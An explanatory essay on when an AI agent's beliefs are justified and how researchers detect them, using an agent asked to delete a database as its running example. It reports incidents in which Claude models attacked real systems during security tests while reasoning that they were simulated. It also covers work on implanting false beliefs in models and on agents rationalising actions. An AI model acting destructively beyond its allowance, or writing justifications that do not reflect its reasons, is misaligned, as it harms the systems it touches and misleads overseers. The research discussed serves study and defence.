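# Justified belief and calibrated confidence in AI agents that act on their own beliefs

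## What an AI agent takes to be true, and what makes a belief justified

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and reads the results. Today's agents are usually built on language models. Each action depends on what the agent believes about its surroundings, and if that belief is wrong, even a competently performed action can do damage. Several older fields are relevant to this problem. Epistemology, a branch of philosophy, studies what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Statistical research covers how to measure confidence, and decision theory covers how much confidence an action needs.

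Suppose an engineer at an online shop gives an agent access to the company's servers, tells it that the database orders_2 is a test copy, and asks it to delete the database. The agent has the technical permissions to do so but has not looked inside. If orders_2 contains only invented customers, deleting it frees some disk space and does no harm, but if it is the live database, the shop loses its order records.

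Four questions about this agent are easy to confuse. The first is whether orders_2 is in fact a test copy, which depends on the database and not on the agent's reasoning. The second is whether the agent's evidence, here one sentence from an engineer plus whatever the name suggests, supports the belief. The third is how confident the agent is, that is, what probability it gives to the claim. The fourth is whether it may delete the database, which depends on further facts, such as whether the engineer has the authority to order a deletion and how much harm a mistake would do.

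Most combinations of these answers are possible. The engineer may have misremembered the name, which leaves the agent with decent evidence for a false belief. The agent may have guessed correctly from the name alone, and it may be 99% sure with only that guess to go on. (An agent is well calibrated if, of the claims it holds with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be true.) An agent whose belief is true, well supported and held with sensible confidence may still not be entitled to delete anything, because the engineer who asked has no authority over that server.

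In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a formal treatment of when an AI system may rely on a message, Alglave and Cousot (2026) define separate assessments, first for a claim and then for the step that uses it. In their running example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent can still see the record, which remains true of the old draft but doesn't justify submitting the new one. For the step, they therefore also require current evidence, authority, and a permissible change to the world.

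### What reaches an agent, and what it takes from it

"Belief" here means whatever an agent treats as true when it reasons and acts. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, to describe how a system responds, without taking a position on the separate question of whether it has mental states. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent broadly as something that can act on its environment to reach goals, given its beliefs about that environment.

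Those beliefs have four sources. The first is training, which stores a large amount of information about the world in a model's parameters. The agent may have learned that databases with "test" or "copy" in their names are usually disposable, but it will have learned nothing about this shop's servers. The second is instructions, which consist of a system prompt that sets standing constraints and a user prompt that contains the current request. The engineer's message is an instruction that contains both a claim (orders_2 is a test copy) and a command (delete it), and the authority to give the command doesn't make the claim true.

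Tool outputs are what commands and services return. They are the agent's nearest thing to perception, and they can be partial. For example, a query from an account with restricted permissions may return no rows from a table that holds a million. Memory covers the agent's own notes and the record of its earlier steps. The software around the model selects what the model receives at each call, and Alglave and Cousot point out that it may summarise earlier messages and lose their wording. "Probably a test copy, not checked" can easily become "test copy". They treat a summary that changes the claim as a new message, which needs its own check.

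An agent's perceived truth is everything it treats as true, whatever the source. Established evidence is narrower, covering only evidence that someone has checked by a method others can repeat and that does not depend on the agent's own word. If the agent queries orders_2, finds only customers from a published set of dummy data, and keeps the query so that the engineer can run it again, that is established evidence. A line in the agent's notes that the database "has been verified" is not established evidence, even if the agent wrote it in good faith.

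An agent can treat as true something nobody has established, and it can also miss an established fact, for example one recorded in a register of live systems that it has no reason to open. Alglave and Cousot model something close to this with three bodies of knowledge: what the people in charge of the application accept about the domain, what follows from the available sources, and what follows from the messages actually selected for the agent. Within each body, there can be support for a claim, for its negation, for both, or for neither, so a lack of support for "orders_2 is live" is not support for "orders_2 is a copy". They call a claim reliable only if the system asserts it, each of the three bodies supports it, and a source backs that specific claim. The people who run the application have to supply the accepted knowledge, and the method does not verify it. If the shop's register of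 live systems is out of date, the shop can lose its orders even though every formal check passes.

### Justification from evidence

A belief is justified (some philosophers write "warranted") when it has good enough grounds, though it can still be false. Accounts differ on what counts as good grounds.

The most immediately appealing account is that only evidence matters. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that an attitude toward a claim (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) is justified for someone at a given moment if and only if it fits the evidence they have then. For example, our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so only suspension is justified. Suspension is surely also right for an agent that has only the name orders_2 to go on. If the agent also has the engineer's sentence, belief probably fits, since engineers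 mostly know which of their databases are copies.

On this account, justification doesn't depend on how responsibly someone inquires. Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher who thinks it does, describes a headstrong young physicist so absorbed in his own success that he fails even to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith concludes that the physicist's belief in his theory is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee disagree. If the physicist noticed that someone was objecting, he has evidence against his theory. If he noticed nothing, his evidence hasn't changed since before the talk, so his belief is as justified as it was then, however poorly the episode reflects on him. By the same reasoning, an agent that never bothered to look inside orders_2 can be justified in believing that orders_2 is a copy. People who run servers will find this hard to accept, but they may be bothered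 more by the deletion than by the belief.

Evidentialists can still criticize an agent that has good evidence and ignores it. In another of Kornblith's cases, Alfred has excellent reasons for a conclusion but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. Feldman and Conee agree that something is wrong with Alfred's belief and say that it is not well founded. A well-founded belief is justified and based on evidence that it fits, and no larger body of the believer's evidence counts against it. If the agent's context contains a query result proving that orders_2 is a copy, but the agent believes this because otherwise it could not finish its task, its belief is justified but not well founded. Because the larger body of evidence also matters, an agent cannot base a well-founded belief on the engineer's sentence while ignoring the traffic log two messages later.

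Applying this to software requires deciding which evidence an agent has, a problem the two philosophers didn't need to face because they wrote about people. The agent may have opened a file forty steps ago that the surrounding software has since dropped from its context. It may have a fact in its parameters that no prompt has yet brought out. The principle can't be applied until someone decides whether the agent has such evidence, and whether the agent is justified will depend on that decision.

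### Justification from a reliable process

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. He observes that the ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. On his account, justification comes in degrees, so someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified than someone who glimpsed it from far away. The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

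Reasoning and memory need a more careful condition, because even flawless reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises. Goldman calls such a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief reached by reasoning is then justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were themselves justified. Suppose the agent assumed at step 3, with no basis, that the server belongs to the development team, and at step 60 infers from this that orders_2 must be a copy. The later belief is unjustified even if the inference is flawless, because justification depends on the belief's whole history. Goldman also concedes in a footnote that, under his principles, a long series of processes can be very unreliable as a whole even when each one is reliable enough to pass. He left this problem alone because ordinary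 talk of justification ignores it, but it is harder to ignore for agents that work through hundreds of steps.

The agent in the example formed its belief by taking the engineer's word, and the belief is justified if users' statements about their own systems are mostly true. But the same process could be described as "taking a user's word about which database is live" or "taking a user's word just before an irreversible deletion", and each description may have a different error rate. Epistemologists call the question of which description to use the generality problem. Goldman recognized it but had no full answer. Feldman and Conee illustrate it with a man who sees a luminous frisbee at night and believes it is a flying saucer, even though he remembers giving his daughter such a frisbee. His process is reliable if described as vision but unreliable if described as believing against obvious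 counter-evidence, and described in complete detail it has probably happened only once. The same problem arises when someone quotes an accuracy figure for an agent, because the figure applies to one class of cases and the deletion at hand belongs to many.

Whether a process justifies a belief may also depend on where the process is reliable. Goldman imagines a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so wishful thinking is reliable there. He suggests, among other replies, that only performance in an environment nobody has manipulated should count. An agent trained in practice environments, where every database was a copy, learned its habits in something like the demon's world. Its assumption that it was working on a copy was always correct in training, but that record should count for very little on the shop's servers.

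### Whether the believer must be able to see the grounds

The two accounts reflect a dispute over access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, the basic idea of internalism is that a person is or can be aware of the basis of a justified belief. Externalists deny that this is necessary. Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, warns that philosophers often confuse two senses of "internalism", one in which the grounds for a belief lie within the thinker and another in which the thinker has access to them. A language model illustrates the difference clearly, because much of what shapes its output lies within its parameters, where the model may have no way to report on it.

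Goldman argues for externalism from cases of forgotten evidence. Someone learned a fact from an excellent source, has since forgotten the source, and could not defend the belief if asked. Goldman thinks the belief is still justified, provided that memory preserved it properly. Agents constantly keep conclusions after losing the evidence for them. Suppose the agent did query orders_2 in the morning and found only dummy customers, but by the afternoon its summary says only "orders_2 is a test copy". On Goldman's view, how well justified the belief is depends on how reliable the query and the summarising were. An internalist who requires the agent to have access to its justification will object that it can no longer tell this line from one it made up.

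The best-known case against the view that reliability is enough for justification comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. A man is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. His clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Feldman and Conee agree with BonJour that the belief is unjustified, because the man has no reason for it. A comparable AI agent would have internal processing that identifies test copies of a database almost without error, but the agent could not point to any feature that marks a database as a test copy. Marchal and colleagues, citing Goldman, mention a reading of justification on which such a system's outputs could count as justified as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

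Neither internalism nor externalism wins outright. In *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, Vahid (2017) argues that externalism plausibly explains why justified beliefs tend to be true but handles victims of systematic deception poorly, since their beliefs seem to most people just as justified as anyone else's. An agent that received only forged tool outputs would be such a victim. Vahid thinks a pluralist view is now a serious option. The conflict may also be milder for agents than for clairvoyants. Feldman and Conee note that we trust our eyes partly because other people and our other senses have confirmed them so often, and that record is itself evidence. Similarly, if someone measures how often an agent identifies test copies correctly and tells it the result, both the agent and the engineer can cite that result as a reason to trust the agent's identifications.

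### True by luck

A belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) shows this with an example. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it.

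Suppose that in the database case the engineer looks up orders_3 and finds that it is a copy, but mistakenly tells the agent that orders_2 is a copy. Unknown to her, a colleague moved the live data elsewhere the night before and left a copy under the name orders_2. The agent believes her, deletes orders_2 and does no harm. Anyone who grades agents by outcomes will record a success, although her message was true only by luck and the same exchange a day earlier would have destroyed the orders.

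### Defeaters

Evidence that once justified a belief can later stop justifying it, even if the evidence itself hasn't changed. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls a conclusion defeasibly justified when the evidence makes it reasonable but further information, called a defeater, could force one to retract it. Nearly everything an agent concludes about a computer system is defeasible, including the assumption that what was true a moment ago is still true. Pollock argues that no one could do without this assumption. For example, someone who reads two clocks in turn and reports that they agree is assuming that the first did not jump while he looked at the second. The assumption that nothing has changed fails in the case of Oma's edited draft.

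Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. For example, a man who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white, and then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that not all of them are. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. If Simon, whom the man trusts, then tells him that Herbert is incompetent, the man learns nothing new about swans, and Herbert may have been right by accident, but the man no longer has a reason to believe what Herbert said.

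A log showing that real customers placed orders in orders_2 a minute ago is a rebutting defeater, and after reading it the agent should believe that the database is live. The news that the engineer has been working from a two-year-old list of servers is an undercutting defeater. The agent should then go back to having no view, because an old list can still be right. An agent that registers only direct contradictions will miss undercutting defeaters altogether, because they aren't about orders_2 itself.

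A defeater can itself be defeated. If Simon is right about Herbert, the man may go back to believing that all swans are white. When two equally trusted people disagree about whether it is raining, Pollock says that someone in a windowless room should withhold belief. An agent is in a similar position when two engineers disagree about orders_2, except that it can usually check for itself.

Goldman holds that a defeater can count even if the believer fails to take it into account. In his example, Jones has real memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, lie to him that he had amnesia and that the memories he formed afterward are false. Jones dismisses the story and goes on believing his memories. Memory is a reliable process for him, yet Goldman judges the beliefs unjustified. He therefore amends his theory so that a belief also loses its justification if a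 reliable process available to the believer would have led him to give it up. Such processes include recalling evidence one already has and thinking through what it implies. Goldman declines to include gathering new evidence, so his view roughly agrees with Feldman and Conee's conclusion about the physicist. On both accounts, an agent that ignores the traffic log in its context is unjustified in believing that orders_2 is a copy, while an agent that never fetched the log may be justified. If the second agent ought to fetch the log before deleting anything, that is because of the harm the deletion could do.

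## How to find out what an AI agent believes

Suppose the agent has deleted orders_2, which held the live orders, and the engineer wants to know whether it believed the database was a test copy. Its notes contain the sentence "orders_2 is a test copy". The agent could have written that because it believed it, because the engineer had said it, or because it was already going to delete the database and a justification is a natural thing to write before a deletion. The engineer needs to know what the agent believed before judging whether that belief was justified.

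### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models form no beliefs, so there would be nothing to find. A language model takes in a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. They describe this as a random walk on a graph whose edges carry probabilities learned from human writing. On their view, nothing in the walk refers to the world or tests a claim against evidence, the same procedure produces true and false sentences, and an apparently stable conclusion is just a region of high probability. They think this also holds for systems with search tools and external memory, which make a system more convincing but don't give it knowledge.

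If they are right, the agent never believed that orders_2 was a copy, and it produced the sentence because similar sentences tend to follow requests like the engineer's.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) answers an earlier version of this argument. The paper objects that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it works. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things because that helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text may likewise track whether sentences are true because that helps it predict. Whether any model does this is an empirical question. The paper accepts that the answer may be no, in which case there would be little use in talking about a model's beliefs.

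There is also a long tradition of attributing beliefs based on behaviour alone. If someone can choose between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this would work for language models, because the models can't collect the dollar and, at the time, did little except output text. That doubt is weaker now, because an agent that runs commands for hours leaves a long record of choices. For example, if it backs up orders_2 before deleting it, it is acting as though the contents might matter, whatever it wrote in its notes.

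### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and recomputes that list through many layers before it produces output. Researchers with access to the model can record and alter these intermediate numbers, called activations. A belief-like representation would be a pattern in the activations that separates claims the model treats as true from claims it treats as false, and that helps determine its output. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small separate model that receives only the activations and classifies each statement as one the language model takes to be true or false.

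They set four standards for such a mark. One of them, accuracy, requires the mark to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, because whoever controls the training data and the prompt could trick a model into believing terrible things. They chose truth because it is easier to test and explains success better.

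A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. On a list of settled facts, the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so the probe may have learned to detect either of those properties instead. In 2023, other researchers trained probes that scored over 80% on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped to between 40% and 60%.

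A coherent model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also mark paraphrases alike and compound sentences consistently with their parts. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't mark both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. Many properties besides belief can pass this test, though. For example, a model that marked sentences by whether most Westerners believe them would also be roughly coherent.

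Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work on every subject, so a probe trained on sentences about cities must also work on sentences about databases. Without uniformity, researchers could not read an agent's beliefs in areas where the right answer is unknown, which is where they would most like to read them. Early evidence was mildly against uniformity, because the direction in activation space that encoded truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

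The use criterion requires the model to rely on the mark when it produces its output. For example, a researcher might push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true toward false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the mark as a belief.

All four standards are matters of degree. For an agent, use matters most, because a mark that had no influence on the deletion can't explain it. Use is also the hardest to test, because how anyone acts on a belief also depends on their motives. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to inform people and a model that aims to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave quite differently.

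They leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time, which is a gap for agents. If a probe marks "orders_2 is a copy" as true at step 3 and false at step 40, the agent may have changed its mind or may never have had a settled view.

### Four methods and how they fail

Anthropic used four methods in September 2026 to investigate incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests. It also described the weaknesses of each method.

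The most direct way to find out what an agent believes is to read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. An agent alternates between this text and tool calls, so a reader can match each action with the reasoning just before it. In the database case, the reader would look for where the agent considers whether orders_2 is live. But models don't always write down everything that influences their actions. If the reasoning never mentions real customers, the reader can't tell whether the agent silently dismissed the possibility or never considered it.

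An investigator can also question the agent by cutting the recorded transcript at some point, inserting a question, and sampling the model's answer. This can reveal things the reasoning left out, but the answers are sensitive to wording. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" frequently drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question also suggests an idea to the model, so an agent that answers "yes, orders_2 might be live" may be reporting a doubt it already had or forming one only because it was asked.

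Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, uses two conditions from the philosophy of testimony to decide when a model's statement about itself is evidence of what it reports. The statement has to be about the model that produces it, and the reported state has to help cause the statement. For example, a friend's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain because the rain is one of the reasons she made it. Šekrst tested small models, of at most 1.4 billion parameters, mainly on claims about consciousness, and found none that met both conditions. When asked for its own diary, one model trained as an assistant described a typical human day. Removing the formatting that normally surrounds a chat changed the models' self-descriptions more than any deliberate rewording of the question did. Results from models this small are weak evidence about current agents, but the causal condition applies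 to those agents too. If the agent would say "I believed it was a copy" whatever its internal state had been, the statement gives the engineer no evidence of what it believed.

Resampling tests an agent's beliefs through its actions rather than its own reports. If an agent has deleted a database, the investigator can edit the transcript from before the deletion, for instance by adding an order placed a minute ago to a query result, and run the model from that point many times. A grader, usually another language model, counts how often the agent still deletes the database, and the investigator compares this with the count for the unedited transcript. To follow the agent for several steps, she needs another model to invent the tool outputs.

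The edits and invented outputs may not resemble what the agent would have encountered. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so the agent may just be continuing bad behaviour from it. If the edit makes no difference, it is unclear whether the agent failed to take in the new order or took it in and deleted the database anyway. Anthropic tried to distinguish these cases by asking the agent a question at the end of the edited run. This helps, but the answer has the same problems as other self-reports.

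The last method is to read activations. Anthropic mainly used two tools. A natural language autoencoder takes an activation and describes in a paragraph what it encodes. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a body of text, so a high score for "perhaps" may indicate doubt. The autoencoder's descriptions can include false details and the lens scores only single words, so Anthropic gives weight to cases where the two agree.

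Even an accurate description can mislead. While one model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, the autoencoder produced the phrase "building a justification for continuing". This could show that the model was rationalising, but Anthropic notes that it could also just describe the text the model was writing.

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a fair reason to expect fewer misreadings, but it doesn't help if the agent doesn't know why it acted or doesn't report its reasons honestly. Resampling and activation readings don't depend on the agent's self-knowledge or honesty, but they leave more room for interpretation. Language models did much of the grading, and the investigators could not check all of it by hand, so they trusted differences between conditions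 more than any single rate.

### Saying one thing and acting on another

An agent's statements and actions come from the same model, but they can have different causes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants, recommends some of them partly because of race or gender, and justifies its choices by their qualifications. The justification could be plausible even if it played no part in the recommendation. In the database case, the engineer's command might be enough to cause the deletion, and the agent might say "orders_2 is a test copy" only because that fits the deletion. Changing the evidence about orders_2 would then change the agent's statement but not its action.

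Even without a hidden motive, a model may treat a claim as true in one kind of task and false in another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually follows an inverse square law). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Relying on only one of these tests would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the law, depending on the test. It seems better to say that the model had no single belief about it.

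### Implanting false beliefs

The inverse cube law was one of 24 false claims in that experiment. Nobody knows in advance what a model believes, but researchers who implant a belief know what they tried to put in. They can then check whether it behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way.

Slocum and colleagues ranked their claims by plausibility. The most plausible were invented news dated after the model's training data ended, and the least plausible flatly contradicted basic science. They implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. First, they told the model the claim, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts. Second, they edited the parts of the model associated with the claim. Third, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that were written as if the claim were true and mixed with an equal number of ordinary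 web pages.

Then they tested whether the model used each belief in related tasks and kept it when challenged. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

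Editing performed poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both produced models that used all but the most absurd false claims in practical tasks and distantly related estimates. Under pressure, prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. In a separate test, extra reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens did little to dislodge the implanted beliefs.

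A prompted claim looks like a belief until someone challenges it. That matters because agents learn most of what they know about their surroundings from prompts and tool outputs. The comparison isn't exact, because most of the prompted claims contradicted something the model had learned in training, while nothing in training contradicts "orders_2 is a test copy". An agent may hold that claim more firmly than the prompted model held its claim about cake temperature, only because nothing the agent has learned conflicts with it.

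Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted ones. The probes mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the falsehood was implanted by prompting or by document training. This counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that there is no internal difference between true and false continuations. The model picks tokens by the same procedure in both cases, but a simple classifier can detect a difference in the activations that feed into that procedure. The result is limited evidence about belief, because the probes also mostly classified the prompted claims as true, and the model later abandoned those claims when questioned.

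In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of them, but missed all the invented news dated after the training data ends and three of the five invented events dated before then. Detecting a false claim also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

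Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, addressed the weakness of prompting. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, and put each document's fact before it in a marked field of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the field, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that has absorbed this fact should give a high elevation when asked how far above sea level Canada's capital is, without mentioning the field.

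The paper's "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the fact and never cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of that rise comes from this definition. In a smaller run, the original model acted on the supplied fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. An answer that says "according to the facts provided" counts as a failure to believe. This suits researchers who want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, but an engineer would much rather have an agent that writes "the engineer says orders_2 is a copy" than one that writes "orders_2 is a copy".

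Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the trained model was stating false facts without believing them. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to decode middle-layer activations into words, then counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, which is some evidence that it wasn't silently rejecting what it said.

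They then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact and never naming its source in its reasoning or its answer. The belief rate rose on several tests. They concede that this training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believed the fact. The same could be true of any agent whose developers reward it for how its reasoning reads.

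Sutradhar and Roger make no claim about whether a model believes facts about its own situation. They measured only behaviour for those facts, and behaviour can't distinguish a model that believes such a fact from one that goes along with what it was told. "You are working on a test copy" is a fact of this kind.

### Telling a belief from a fact

Asking an agent what it or the engineer believes assumes that the agent can tell "someone believes this" from "this is true". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models on this distinction with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one kind of task, a speaker says "I believe that" followed by a false statement, and the model has to say whether the speaker believes it. The right answer is yes, because the question is about what the speaker believes.

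The models averaged 86% on scenarios built from true statements and did markedly worse on false ones. They also scored lower on the speaker's own beliefs (54.4%) than on a third person's (80.7%). They often corrected the false statement instead of confirming that someone believed it. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, have long since been replaced, so these percentages are little evidence of how current agents perform. The same confusion would still harm an investigation, because an agent that has since learned that orders_2 was live might deny that the engineer ever believed otherwise.

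The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests whether 41 models with publicly available weights take account of what a character in a story knows. Only 34% did so when the story merely implied what the character knew, and larger models were more sensitive to this. Both models and people were also more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". An investigator who asks an agent what it "thought" about orders_2 may be nudging it toward an answer.

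### What Anthropic took back

Anthropic publicly made the mistake of relying on stated belief. On July 30, 2026, it reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said", and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. By then it had applied all four methods and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward the simulation story despite considerable evidence against it. It stayed cautious about the most serious case, describing the activation readings as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect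 its internal state.

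## Where a belief came from: sources and their reliability

Even if the investigation shows that the agent believed orders_2 was a test copy, whether the belief was justified depends on where it came from. The agent could have written the same sentence in its notes based on an engineer's message, a two-year-old wiki page or its own guess, and these don't deserve the same trust.

### Seven routes to an agent

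Claims reach an agent by seven main routes: training, the operator's instructions, users, retrieved documents, tool outputs, its own earlier notes, and other agents.

Training is most reliable on subjects that rarely change and that many texts agree on. It is least reliable on recent events and on information private to one company, and an agent may not notice when a question concerns either of these. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) reports a small model that gave a country's former capital as the current one, with an average probability of 0.94 for the words of its answer.

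The operator, the company that deploys the agent, usually gives its instructions in the system prompt. The operator set up the environment, so the agent should give a lot of weight to what the operator says about whether a server is live. But somebody wrote that prompt before the task began, perhaps for a different deployment. In the 2026 incidents, Claude's instructions contained the false claim that it had no internet access.

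Users are reliable about some things and not others. The engineer surely knows what she wants the agent to delete, but she may confuse orders_2 with orders_3, and the agent often can't confirm that she is the person typing. Retrieved documents, such as web pages and internal wikis, can correct what a model learned in training because people update them. They can also be out of date, describe a different system, or come from someone who wants to mislead the agent.

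A tool output is trustworthy if the tool measures what the agent thinks it measures and nothing corrupts the result before it reaches the agent. A query that reads yesterday's snapshot of orders_2 is weak evidence about whether customers are using the database now. The agent's own notes are only as reliable as the information it based them on, and they can become false while the agent is doing something else. A report from another agent is strong evidence if that agent ran its own query. If it only read the first agent's notes, its agreement adds no evidence, though its report may look identical to one based on a separate query.

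### When being told something is a reason to believe it

In philosophy, testimony is any statement that someone offers as true. Most of what reaches an agent from operators, users, documents and other agents is testimony. David Hume held that we should trust it only as far as experience has shown such statements to be true. Thomas Reid held that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to.

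On Reid's view, the agent may believe the engineer about orders_2 until it reads the traffic log. Hume's view also allows the agent to believe her, but only if it first has some evidence that engineers are usually right about such things. The evidence need not be about this particular engineer. The agent can rely on a general record of how often people identify their own databases correctly, if the record covers cases like this one.

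How much a statement should be trusted can also depend on who makes it. Loi gives the example of an oncologist and a nutritionist talking about chemotherapy. The oncologist deserves more trust on that subject because of what her work allows her to find out, not simply because of her title. At the shop, the person who maintains the databases is better placed to know about orders_2 than an analyst who once received a file from it.

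Loi also discusses statements that damage the speaker's own interests, such as a tobacco executive's admission that smoking is harmful. We tend to believe these because the speaker had a reason to keep quiet. If the engineer writes that orders_2 is live and that she has mislabelled it for a year, her embarrassment is some evidence that she means it. Loi says this inference holds only if the speaker really made the statement, the damage is real and bears on whether she is reliable, and the listener knows enough about the situation to judge it. An impostor who wanted to stop the deletion could write the same confession without embarrassing himself.

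### Counting one report several times

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that orders_2 is a copy. It then gets three reports that it is, each four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. If the reports are independent, the agent multiplies the odds by four each time:

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds are 64 to 1 and the probability is 64/65, or 98.5%.

Now suppose the reports are the engineer's message, a wiki page that she wrote, and a note from another agent that read the wiki. Once the agent has her message, the other two would say the same thing whether she is right or wrong. They multiply the odds by one:

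1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 4/5, or 80%.

An agent that requires 95% confidence before deleting a database would delete it in the first case but not in the second. If the agent mistakes copies for independent reports, it will delete the database in both cases.

An intermediate case is one source making three separate observations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this case in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They start from no particular view of how reliable a source is and update on its record. A source that has been right seven times and wrong once has an estimated reliability of 80%, so its first report multiplies the odds by four. Its second multiplies them by only three and its third by 2.5, because all three depend on the same uncertain reliability. The final odds are 30 to 1, or 96.8%. Copies of a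 report still add nothing to the odds.

Huang and colleagues tested whether two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, could learn to count this way. Their prompts described sources with known records and stated which reports repeated earlier ones. They trained one version of each model only on the correct probability for individual cases. They then added eight reports that contained no new evidence, each quoting the model's own previous score. The models' log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) should not have moved, but they moved by about 1.0 and 1.1 on average. A shift of 1.0 takes a belief from 80% up to about 92%, or down to about 60%.

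A second version also trained on pairs of cases, learning to keep its answer after a repetition and to change it by the right amount after a new observation. The drift fell to about 0.1 on both models, and they still responded to new observations about as well as before. The researchers also compared copied reports with new measurements by the same author that gave the same result. The models with ordinary training treated the two almost alike, showing only about 3% and 7% of the difference that the correct calculation gives. With the extra training, they showed 78% and 77%.

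The prompts always contained a correct account of where each report came from, but agents rarely get one. The engineer's wiki page won't show that it has the same origin as her message. Without that information, even a model that counts perfectly will arrive at 98.5%.

### Semantic laundering

An agent can also mistake its own guess for an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call this semantic laundering in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. A poorly supported claim passes through a tool or other interface that the system trusts, and the system then treats the claim as well supported, even though no step has added an observation or applied a validated rule of inference.

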